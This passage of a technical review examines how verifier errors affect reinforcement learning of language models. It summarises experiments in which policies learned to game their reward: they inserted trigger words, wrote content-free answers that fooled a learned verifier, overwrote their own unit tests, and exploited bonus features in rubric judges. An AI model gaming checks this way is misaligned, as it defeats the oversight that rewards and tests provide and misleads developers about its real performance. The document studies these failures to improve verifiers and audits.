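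Plesner and colleagues also show that two verifiers with the same error rates can give different signals. Suppose a single random decision reverses all the rewards in a group 30% of the time. The advantages are then right in 70% of groups and reversed in 30%. Suppose instead that two independent decisions, each with a 30% chance, determine whether the verifier rejects all correct results in a group and whether it accepts all wrong ones. The advantages are then right in 49% of groups, reversed in 9% and zero in 42%. The average signal is 0.4 times the correct one in both cases, but its variance is half as large in the second. Balanced accuracy determines the average signal but not its variance across groups.

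Random flips are also a poor imitation of an inaccurate reward model. Lv and colleagues trained policies on open-ended questions with preference reward models that were 65%, 75% and 85% accurate. The 75% and 85% models produced similar policies, and the 65% model produced a clearly worse one. But the 65% model's scores had only about a third of the variance of the 85% model's, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of accuracy.

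### When slower learning lowers the final score

Random errors that only slow learning still lower the final score if the number of training steps is fixed. A policy that learns at half speed ends training about where it would otherwise have been halfway through.

A KL penalty can make the loss permanent, because the policy settles where the penalty's pull toward the starting point balances the push from the reward. Since random errors weaken the push but not the pull, the balance point is closer to the start. Rad and colleagues derive this for GRPO. If the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the best policy has a simple form:

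odds of a correct answer = starting odds × exp(*J* / β)

where β is the weight of the KL penalty and the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*). Suppose the policy starts at 20% accuracy and β is 0.1. The best achievable accuracy is over 99.9% with a perfect verifier, 97% when *J* is 0.5 and 65% when *J* is 0.2. Further training can't close this gap, but a smaller β can.

These effects help explain the large losses in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which flipped rewards independently for each answer. Gupta and Joshi report that the flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model. The runs used a fixed number of epochs and a KL penalty but omitted clipping, which limits how much a single update can change the policy. In a short test, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points. The paper proposes a correction based on known or estimated error rates. In the simplest case,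 the correction divides the signal by *J*, which restores its average strength but magnifies the random noise by the same factor.

### Unit tests that repeat their mistakes

Real verifiers often repeat their errors. A weak test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time, so the error doesn't average out over training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tested the effect of such errors in an experiment whose main hypotheses and analyses were preregistered.

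Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks. In one set of runs, the reward came from the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it came from about 105 additional tests per task, taken from MBPP+. Each set had five runs of 400 steps, and everything else was the same. Zhang scored both sets of policies on new problems using the additional tests from MBPP+.

Policies trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward because the verifier was more lenient, not because the policies were better. On the new problems, they scored only 0.20 points worse (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74, where a negative number means they did better).

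The false positives did little measurable harm, probably because the policy did not learn to produce more of them. Their share of the accepted programs stayed at about 15% throughout training, and the untrained model already made most of the same kinds of mistakes. Errors that a policy learns to produce during training can do far more damage.

A static audit before training predicted which tasks would have misleading rewards, though those rewards caused little overall loss. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the additional ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among accepted programs during training.

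The experiment had limited ability to detect harm because both rewards improved accuracy on new MBPP problems by only 2.3 to 2.9 points. Even a loss of 0.7 points would be about a quarter of that gain. In an exploratory analysis, the policies trained on the original tests were 1.6 points worse on new problems with weak original tests, but this result depended on a few tasks and did not clearly recur in other models. A larger model or longer training might also give a different result.

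### Gains from random rewards

A policy can improve even when the reward contains no information about correctness. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The theory predicts no improvement from random rewards, because *J* is zero. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

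Researchers disagree about the cause of these gains. One explanation is that clipping strengthens the model's existing habits, such as reasoning in the style of computer code, which happen to help in mathematics. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, versus 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. But a third study found gains in other model families too. It attributes them to the strength of the starting model and argues that the bias from clipping is too small to explain them.

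Lv and colleagues found a similar effect with a reward that did not depend on the answer. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using any of 40 phrases, such as "First I need to", and its accuracy on MATH-500 reached 70.2% before declining as its answers grew too long. With rewards that checked the answer, accuracy reached 75.9%, so most of the improvement did not require verification.

A large gain after training is therefore weak evidence that the verifier is good. Training the same policy with random rewards gives a baseline, and only the improvement beyond it can come from the verifier's judgments. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B experiment, that improvement was 7.7 of the 29.1 points.

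## Errors that training can teach a policy to produce

A verifier's error rate on a fixed test set weights each kind of error by how often it occurs there. But if the verifier always accepts one kind of wrong answer, training rewards the policy for producing it and makes it more common. A kind of wrong answer too rare to affect the error rate before training can account for most of the policy's answers afterwards.

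A verifier's systematic errors depend on some feature of the answer or the problem, and a policy may learn to produce that feature. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Random errors can't spread in this way, because nothing in an answer determines whether the verifier will misjudge it.

### A rare error that takes over

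Suppose a policy solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, and once in 1,000 attempts it writes a particular wrong answer that the verifier always accepts. If the verifier makes no other mistakes, its false positive rate is 0.1% and its *J* is 0.999, almost perfect by either measure. But in 10,000 attempts it accepts about one correct answer and ten wrong ones, so about 91% of the rewarded answers are wrong.

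Random errors at the same rate would also make 91% of the accepted answers wrong, but those answers would have nothing in common. Any particular wrong answer would pass only 0.1% of the time, while a correct one would always pass, so training would favor correct answers. With the systematic error, the wrong answer always passes too, and it starts out ten times as common as the correct one.

The simple policy used earlier, with a separate logit for each answer, shows what happens next. Here it needs three logits: one for the correct answer, one for the accepted wrong answer and one for everything else. With exact gradients, training goes through these stages:

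| | Start | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 0.11% | 50% | 99% |
| Answers correct | 0.01% | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 90.9% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 50% | 99% |

The true success rate rises at first and then falls, while the reward keeps rising. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would change how fast the policy moves but not the path it takes.

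A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem either. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the starting probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. The wrong answer therefore stays ten times as likely as the correct one, however strong the penalty is.

A fixed test set could easily miss this error. A sample of 1,000 wrong answers from the starting policy has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it, and a test set built from other models' answers may not contain any.

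### When the share of wrong answers grows

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the general condition for this kind of growth. They assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer, and exact gradients. Let *q* be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For the correct answers (*G*), the wrongly accepted ones (*H*) and the rejected ones (*N*), let *s* be the gradient of the log of the group's total probability, which is the direction in which a change to the policy's parameters raises that probability fastest. The share *q* grows exactly when

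(*s*_H − *s*_G) · (*s*_G − *s*_N) + *q* × |*s*_H − *s*_G|² > 0

The first term is positive if changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. The second term is never negative and increases with *q*, so growth in the share can lead to further growth. The condition applies to a single moment in training, and the gradients change as training proceeds.

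With three separate logits, the first term is −1 and the second is 2*q*, so the share of wrong answers grows if more than half of the accepted answers are wrong, as in the example. Real models share parameters between answers, so the threshold can be much lower than half. If the first term is positive, an error can become more common even when *q* is close to zero.

In a simulation, Moya and colleagues varied only the starting value of *q*. At 10%, true accuracy and reward both rose. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

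In another experiment, a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, was trained to replace digits in a sequence according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that had the right ending but a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

The training data does not reveal such a failure, because the policy's answers, the verdicts and the gradients would all be the same if every accepted answer were correct. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using only this data can distinguish the two cases. Outside labels can distinguish them. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the labels to correct the updates, accuracy on the digit task reached 95.2%.

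The distinction between noisy and corrupted rewards is older than language-model training. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a boat-racing program that earned a high score by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race. They prove that if there is no limit on how rewards can be corrupted, no learning method can do much better in the worst case than the worst possible policy.

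A proxy that is good before training can therefore be bad afterwards. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as a case where a proxy correlates with the true reward on a base policy's behavior, but optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In the paper's traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally, but the correlation breaks down once a policy optimizes for speed.

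The best-known measurements of this effect concern preference reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as the oracle and trained smaller ones on its judgments. As they optimized a policy against a small reward model, the oracle reward first rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the oracle reward was close to

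*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was slower. The simple noise model described earlier can't explain the decline, because it predicts a steady rise. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those on which the reward models were trained.

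For such real-valued rewards, whether a KL penalty helps depends on how common extreme errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if these errors are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution), some policies earn arbitrarily high reward with no real improvement, despite the penalty. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, in which case the penalty can work.

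### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran the most controlled test of systematic errors in a correctness verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. A program can check these answers exactly, so Egashira and colleagues could add chosen errors to the verifier and still track the oracle reward. (*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also tracks an exact oracle beside the training reward.)

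They trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, sampling four answers to each of 64 new problems per step. The table shows accuracy on 500 other problems.

| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
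| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish four outcomes:

- In ideal training, the verifier makes almost no errors at any stage.
- In delayed training, the oracle reward rises more slowly but ends at a similar level.
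- At a plateau, it rises and then stalls well below the ideal level.
- In a collapse, it eventually falls, sometimes almost to zero.

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, although when the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model had still not caught up after 500 steps. Systematic false positives caused plateaus and collapses. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, the false positive rate was close to 100% by about step 50, so nearly every answer earned the same reward and the policy had almost nothing to learn from.

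Part of the improvement in any of these runs may come from less random answers rather than better arithmetic. Sampling at a lower temperature, which makes answers less random, raises Qwen's accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3% without any training, so the plateaus at 64% to 69% are less impressive than they look.

Even a very high false negative rate doesn't necessarily stop a policy from learning. In one experiment, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so it rejected almost all correct answers at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual. A policy can't work around false negatives if the verifier rejects all answers to one type of problem, because those problems then provide no training signal.

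The main pattern was the same across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. However, the errors were artificial, and each run had a simple rule that the policy could discover. Real verifiers may have several weaknesses at once, some of which depend on the problem as well as the answer.

### Why one word is worse than another

The words "Certainly" and "python" each guaranteed a reward, but they led to very different policies. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then solved the problem normally. The one rewarded for "python" wrote computer code instead of just inserting the word into its usual answer. It could not run the code and made up the output, so rewarding the word also rewarded a bad way of doing arithmetic.

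Egashira and colleagues measure this connection with the conditional advantage of a trigger, *C*(*t*):

*C*(*t*) = average of *A*\* over the answers that contain trigger *t*

Here *A*\* is an answer's group-relative advantage computed with the exact checker. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are more often correct than other answers to the same problem. They computed it from 10,240 answers by the untrained OLMo model, then trained the model about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

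| Trigger phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. With the phrase "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first, because learning to solve the problems also made the phrases more common. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage faded and did little harm.

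OLMo lost 6 points when the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers at random, but it ended up unable to do the task when the verifier initially accepted only the wrong answers containing "reason step by". A stock phrase fits every problem, so rewarding it on one problem probably makes it more likely on all the others. Each sum has its own answer, so rewarding a wrong answer to one sum probably affects the others less.

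Every phrase in this experiment appeared in at least 5% of the starting answers, so the results provide little evidence about triggers as rare as the one in the worked example.

The verifier also has to reward an error reliably for a policy to learn it. When the verifier accepted answers with "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's accuracy started to fall, then recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the error, and training was close to ideal. Correct answers always earned the reward, so they became the better choice.

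### A smaller error region that does more harm

In another test, Egashira and colleagues compared two verifiers that accepted approximate answers. One accepted answers within a certain distance of the true value on either side, while the other accepted only those on one side, such as answers slightly too high. The one-sided verifier therefore started with a lower false positive rate and would have scored at least as well on any fixed test set.

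It nevertheless trained worse policies, especially with OLMo. The false positive rate rose to nearly 100% with both verifiers, but the errors pushed the policy in different directions. A policy that answers near the middle of the accepted region will be close to the correct answer if the region extends equally far on both sides of it. If the region lies entirely on one side, the correct answer is at its edge, and the policy's answers will be consistently too high or too low.

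### A more accurate verifier that the policy learned to fool

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found the same kind of failure in a verifier that had no deliberately added errors. They started with a rule-based math checker that almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected some correct ones written in unexpected forms. To recover these correct answers, they added a language model that judged only the answers the rules had rejected.

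The first verifier was an existing 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall was 0.49 and its precision 0.68, averaged over four datasets. Fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o raised recall to 0.62 and precision to 0.73.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a mathematics dataset, using either rules alone or rules combined with a verifier model. The policy averaged 41.0 on six mathematics tests before training. At its best checkpoint, it reached 55.0 with the rules alone, 57.3 with the original verifier model added, and 55.6 with the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model was the better classifier, but adding it to the rules gained only 0.6 points, about a quarter of the 2.3 points gained with the original.

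Huang and colleagues regularly sampled answers to 1,000 training problems and used GPT-4o's judgments of them as an oracle reward. With the fine-tuned verifier, the training reward jumped after about 450 steps while the oracle reward fell sharply. The policy had learned to write answers that the verifier accepted even though they had no mathematical content. With the original model as the verifier, or with the rules alone, the two rewards stayed close. A 300-step run, the length used in the PRIME experiments, would have ended before the rewards diverged.

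On two other datasets, the fine-tuned verifier was worse than the rules alone. The table also includes general-verifier, a different trained model with higher static precision and recall.

| Training data | Rules only | Rules + fine-tuned verifier | Rules + general-verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 55.0 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 58.7 | 55.5 | 60.6 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 41.4 | 35.9 | 45.0 |

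(The last row gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a science test on which the untrained policy scored 36.4.)

The static scores of the complete verifiers did not predict these errors. On DeepScaleR, the rules plus the original model had 98.6% precision and 96.8% recall, and the rules plus the fine-tuned model had 98.3% and 97.3%. The scores are almost the same because the rules decide most cases. Both verifiers were also tested on a capable model's attempts to solve the problems, so the scores don't measure how a verifier treats an answer with no content.

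These results don't show that fine-tuning generally makes verifiers worse. General-verifier was also fine-tuned, and it did well on all three datasets. Each result comes from one training run, and the fine-tuned verifier's prompt included the original question, while the untuned verifier's did not.

### Verifiers that score and verifiers that write

After finding these exploits, Huang and colleagues tested how often verifiers accepted 13 kinds of invalid answer to 471 problems, including meaningless text and attempts to persuade the verifier. Verifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict often accepted these answers, in the worst case 77.9% of one kind. Fine-tuning made the DeepSeek model more vulnerable to several kinds. Larger models usually accepted fewer invalid answers, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics still accepted 12.0% on average, ten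 times as many as the general-purpose model of the same size.

The two xVerify models, which give a verdict without writing any reasoning, accepted about 1% or less of each kind in the main results. Huang and colleagues then trained a policy with the larger one added to the rules. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward throughout. The policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.4% when the original DeepSeek model was the added verifier and 17.8% when the fine-tuned one was.

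They suggest two reasons for the difference. An invalid answer can steer the reasoning that a verifier writes, so a verifier that writes no reasoning can't be misled this way. Training only on the final verdict may also teach a model to ignore irrelevant features of the text. Both are plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate either, because the xVerify models also had different training data.

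Verifiers that give a score directly can still be exploited. Gupta and Joshi cite several process reward models that policies learned to exploit, including one that had resisted attacks designed with access to its gradients. When the researchers rephrased the answers of a policy trained against one of these models, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, which means that much of the gain had come from wording. The reward models that Gao and colleagues studied also gave scores directly.

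### Errors that policies never exploit

Many verifier errors that look dangerous do little harm in training. The original DeepSeek model accepted more than a fifth of several kinds of invalid answer, yet the policy never exploited this weakness. The leaky unit tests that Zhang studied also did little damage. A list of a verifier's weaknesses therefore doesn't predict what training will do.

The harm from a verifier's error depends on the policy as much as on the verifier. An error is harmless if the policy never produces the output that triggers it. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote the word, and it trained as well as it did with a perfect verifier. The same model did worse than the base models when the verifier accepted approximate answers. Its accuracy collapsed at most tolerances, probably because it could already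 get close to the right answer and earned no extra reward for being exact.

Some triggers are also hard for a policy to produce reliably. When the verifier accepted any answer whose length fell within a range, the false positive rate usually stayed below 30% and learning was only delayed. The error was most harmful when the range was around 300 tokens, the length that correct answers tended to have anyway.

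Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long policies take to find an error in a judge's scoring. They used rubric judges on open-ended tasks, not verifiers of correctness. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's normal score when an answer had a particular irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise of the answer itself. They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on eight combinations of feature and task, and the policy exploited the bonus in six.

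| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health advice | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health advice | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Output format | Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health advice | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

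The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good answers. Exploitation tended to come earlier in runs with a higher ratio (the rank correlation between the ratio and the step at which exploitation occurred was −0.83), though six runs are very few. This agrees with the finding about conditional advantage, since a feature that accompanies good answers spreads as the policy improves.

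Wang and colleagues suspect that the two combinations without exploitation had a feature too rare for the policy to find in the time available. Once a policy found a feature, use of that feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The output format spread more slowly. When asked to produce that format, Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

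Chance also affects the outcome of training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which ten training runs against a language-model judge differed only in their random seed, and five collapsed. They also report that a policy able to alter the program that checks its work is most likely to learn to cheat when honest rewards are scarce. The hard problem in the worked example is an extreme case, with one honest reward for every ten false ones.

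Earlier training can teach a policy a trigger that it would otherwise rarely produce. In a study of models that could overwrite their own tests, two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone, and their true reward leveled off. Researchers then fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which overwrote the tests. Two of the six began overwriting tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed.

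## Why audits on fresh outputs can also mislead

A verifier's error rates depend on the policy, so developers can audit the verifier at intervals during training. They sample new answers from the current policy, get trusted labels for them and recompute the verifier's error rates or AUC. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. Such audits capture changes in the policy that a fixed test set misses, but in some systems they make a perfect verifier look useless.

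### What fresh answers reveal

The best evidence that the source of the answers matters comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used 14 open models and GPT-4o both to write solutions and to verify them without reference answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers that Llama-3.1-8B wrote, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Its false positive rate therefore rose from 32% to 83%. Even if it accepted every correct answer, its Youden index would be 0.68 on Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 0.17 on Qwen3-32B's.

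The comparison used only problems on which every model gave at least one wrong answer, so the drop doesn't come from testing the two models on different problems. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a verifier can detect. Strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. A separate language-model judge found fewer surface-level errors in stronger models' solutions.

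A test set of weak models' answers can therefore make a verifier look much better than it will be with a strong policy. But this experiment compared different models, not one policy at different stages of training. Gupta and Joshi note that no study had measured this effect directly in reinforcement learning, and they call it a hypothesis for verifiers that use a reference answer. A checker that compares only final answers doesn't read the reasoning, so a well-written mistake is less likely to fool it.

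Fresh audits can also catch errors that the policy learned during training. For example, Huang and colleagues found answers without mathematical content after about 450 steps, which an earlier audit would have missed.

### Must the test answers come from the policy?

Studies of preference reward models disagree about whether test answers should come from the policy being trained. Razin and colleagues argue that accuracy on other models' answers can mislead, because training applies the reward model only to what the policy writes. In their experiment, reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback answers but inaccurate on the policy's own worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. Wen and colleagues found no consistent advantage in sampling test answers from the policy. Of the five test sets they compared, the one with the policy's own answers had the highest rank correlation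 with PPO results but the lowest with best-of-*n* results.

How each group made its reward models probably explains much of the difference. Wen and colleagues flipped different shares of the training labels. A reward model trained on more flipped labels is likely to be worse on answers from any source, so almost any test set will put the ten models in roughly the right order. Razin and colleagues varied whose answers the reward models learned from, which improved accuracy on one source but lowered it on the other. Across their five trained reward models, accuracies on the two sources have a rank correlation of −0.9, so switching the source of the test answers nearly reverses the ranking.

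The policies may also matter. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a fairly weak model whose answers probably differed a lot from those in UltraFeedback. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which may have been closer to the models behind the RewardBench answers.

If this explanation is right, testing on the policy's own answers matters most when the candidate reward models differ in training data or lineage, as published ones usually do. The two studies also measure only which reward model is better. Zhou and colleagues found that nearly all their verifiers became worse at rejecting wrong answers as the generator improved, so a fixed set might rank verifiers correctly and still greatly underestimate their false positive rates on a strong policy's answers.

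### How a better policy can make a good checker look bad

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) describes a problem that fresh answers create when success requires two conditions, *F* and *M*, but the checker scores only *F*. In the paper's main language experiment, a Qwen2.5 model answered GSM8K problems. An answer succeeded if it was in a box, a standard formatting mark (*F*), and was correct (*M*). The checker scored only the format, but the audit compared its scores with overall success.

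Let *q* be the share of failures that already meet *F*. AUC compares a random success with a random failure, and the failure can be of either kind, so

AUC = (1 − *q*) × *A*_own + *q* × *A*_cross

Here *A*_own measures how well the checker does its job. It is the chance that a success outscores an answer that fails *F*, with ties counting half. *A*_cross is the same chance for an answer that meets *F* but fails *M*, a failure the checker is not meant to detect.

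A perfect checker of *F* gives 1 to every answer that meets the condition and 0 to every other answer. It always ranks a success above an answer that fails *F*, so *A*_own is 1. It always gives a success and an answer that fails only *M* the same score, so *A*_cross is ½. Its AUC is therefore

(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × ½ = 1 − *q* / 2

This falls as *q* rises, although the checker never makes a mistake. The GSM8K results show why *q* rises. The policy was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a reinforcement learning loop. The reported success and boxing rates imply these approximate counts per 1,000 answers:

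| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed and correct | 302 | 647 |
| Boxed but wrong | 118 | 333 |
| Not boxed | 580 | 20 |
| Share of failures that are boxed | 17% | 94% |

The policy mostly learned to box its answers. The share of correct answers, boxed or not, rose only from 60% to 65%. Most failures lacked a box before training, and almost none did afterwards. The average *q* across problems rose from 0.16 to 0.96, so by the formula a perfect checker has an AUC of 0.92 before training and 0.52 after.

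Cieślak and Łubiński found almost exactly these values. They also tested a model that designs small 3D-printed engines, which must be feasible to build (*F*) and close to a target mass (*M*). A simulation program checks both conditions.

| | Success rate | *q* | AUC, perfect checker | AUC, trained checker | *A*_own, trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before | 30.2% | 0.16 | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.997 |
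| GSM8K, after | 64.7% | 0.96 | 0.519 | 0.506 | 0.995 |
| Engines, before | 2.6% | 0.33 | 0.833 | 0.802 | 0.951 |
| Engines, after | 13.4% | 0.97 | 0.515 | 0.532 | 0.966 |

The AUC here compares answers to the same problem, so differences in difficulty can't explain the drop. In one engine run, *q* rose from 0.34 to 0.95 within the first 250 of 1,500 training steps. By then the AUC had fallen to 0.54, although only 9% of designs succeeded. In a run that trained only for the right mass, *q* stayed between 0.28 and 0.41 and the AUC changed little. The drop therefore depends on the policy learning to meet the checker's condition faster than the other one.

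A low AUC doesn't prove that the checker is still good, either. For a known AUC *A* and *q* below 1, the possible values of *A*_own run from

max(0, (*A* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)) to min(1, *A* / (1 − *q*))

If we treat the GSM8K averages as describing a single problem, *A*_own must be at least 0.90 before training but could be anything from 0 to 1 afterwards. Real failures can produce the same symptom. In the engine task, another generator learned to exploit the trained checker, which gave its designs an average feasibility of 99.99% although only 1.8% were feasible.

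The AUC still correctly measures how well the checker can pick out successes now. If 98% of answers have a box, checking for boxes can hardly improve selection. But this doesn't mean the checker needs replacing. With 16 answers per problem, combining the trained format checker with a correctness score gave 68.0% success after training, and using an exact format checker instead gave 67.9%, so it was the correctness score that limited success.

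### When the audit prefers a worse checker

In the engine results after training, the imperfect checker has a higher AUC than the perfect one. Its scores contain a little information about mass, which helps it separate successes from feasible designs with the wrong mass. As *q* rises, this advantage affects the AUC more and errors about feasibility affect it less.

Suppose one checker is better on its own failures by Δ_own, and a second is better at separating answers that differ only in *M* by Δ_cross. The audit prefers the second checker when

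*q* > Δ_own / (Δ_own + Δ_cross)

For the engines, the perfect checker leads by 0.034 on its own failures and trails by 0.019 on the others, so the order reverses at a *q* of about 0.64. The actual *q* was 0.97, where the reversal is small (0.532 against 0.515). On GSM8K, no value of *q* reverses the order, because the trained format checker was slightly worse than chance at separating boxed answers by correctness.

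A larger reversal appeared on GoEmotions, a set of short texts labeled with emotions. The checker's condition was that a text expressed no annoyance, and the other condition was no gratitude. At a *q* of 0.52, a checker trained only on annoyance had an AUC of 0.68 for its own condition but 0.44 in the audit. Adding a gratitude score lowered the AUC for its own condition to 0.57 and raised the audit AUC to 0.68. Cieślak and Łubiński chose this pair of emotions after looking at the data, so the result shows that a large reversal can occur but doesn't show how often that happens.

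A model that predicts overall success gets the highest possible audit score, but it isn't always the best selector. On the trained policies' engine designs, a single predictor of success achieved about half of the possible best-of-16 lift. Filtering by feasibility and then choosing the design with predicted mass closest to the target achieved at least 90%. The comparison somewhat favors the second method, because its mass score also measures how far a design is from the target.

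### Retraining on answers without failures

A developer who sees the AUC collapse may retrain the checker on the new answers. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this in a third task, where Llama and Phi models configured programs that detect heartbeats on small devices. A program had to stay within limits on memory, computation and delay (*F*) and detect heartbeats accurately (*M*). For each language model, the researchers trained two small checkers of *F*, a neural network and a set of decision trees, and all four checkers were essentially perfect.

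The trained policies rarely broke the limits. Among problems with both successes and failures, the share with no answer that failed *F* was 100% in four Llama runs and 64% to 72% in six Phi runs. Before training, it was 13% for Llama and 36% for Phi.

The table gives average results for the four checkers. The AUC columns show how well each checker recognizes *F*, first on answers from the original policy and then on answers from Gemma, an unseen model. The last two columns describe the programs chosen by best-of-16 with the checker as a filter. About 15% of choices break the limits with any checker, because some problems have no acceptable candidate.

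| Retraining data | AUC, original policy | AUC, Gemma | Choices that break limits | Choices that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14.8% | 53.0% |
| New answers, labeled for success | 0.72 | 0.59 | 17.9% | 49.1% |
| New answers, labeled for *F* | 0.94 | 0.94 | 15.5% | 52.5% |
| New and old answers, labeled for *F* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 14.8% | 53.0% |

Retraining on overall success damaged all four checkers, because it taught them to reject programs that stayed within the limits but detected heartbeats badly. The audit didn't reveal the damage, since its AUC rose for two checkers and fell for the other two. A rule to retrain whenever the audit AUC fell by 0.05 would have replaced all four perfect checkers with worse ones.

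Correct labels for *F* removed most of the harm. The remaining loss came almost entirely from one checker, the decision trees for Llama, whose AUC fell to 0.77. A lack of failures can therefore hurt a checker even when the labels are correct, but wrong labels did much more damage in this experiment. On GoEmotions, a checker trained on only eight examples of annoyance had an AUC of 0.545. Adding 80 random texts raised it to 0.550, while adding 80 texts expressing annoyance raised it to 0.606.

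Cieślak and Łubiński recorded six predictions before the heartbeat experiment, and five held. They wrongly predicted that retraining on overall success would raise the audit AUC for both Phi checkers by at least 0.05.

### Keeping the failures

The proposed fix is to judge each checker on failures of its own condition and to keep such failures in any retraining data. This requires labeling why each answer failed. If an auditor labels random failures, the number of labels needed for a given precision grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − *q*). On GSM8K, it takes about 21 times as many labels after training as before, because only four in 100 failures then lack a box. When the current policy produces no such failures, the auditor has to add some from another source, such as the original policy.

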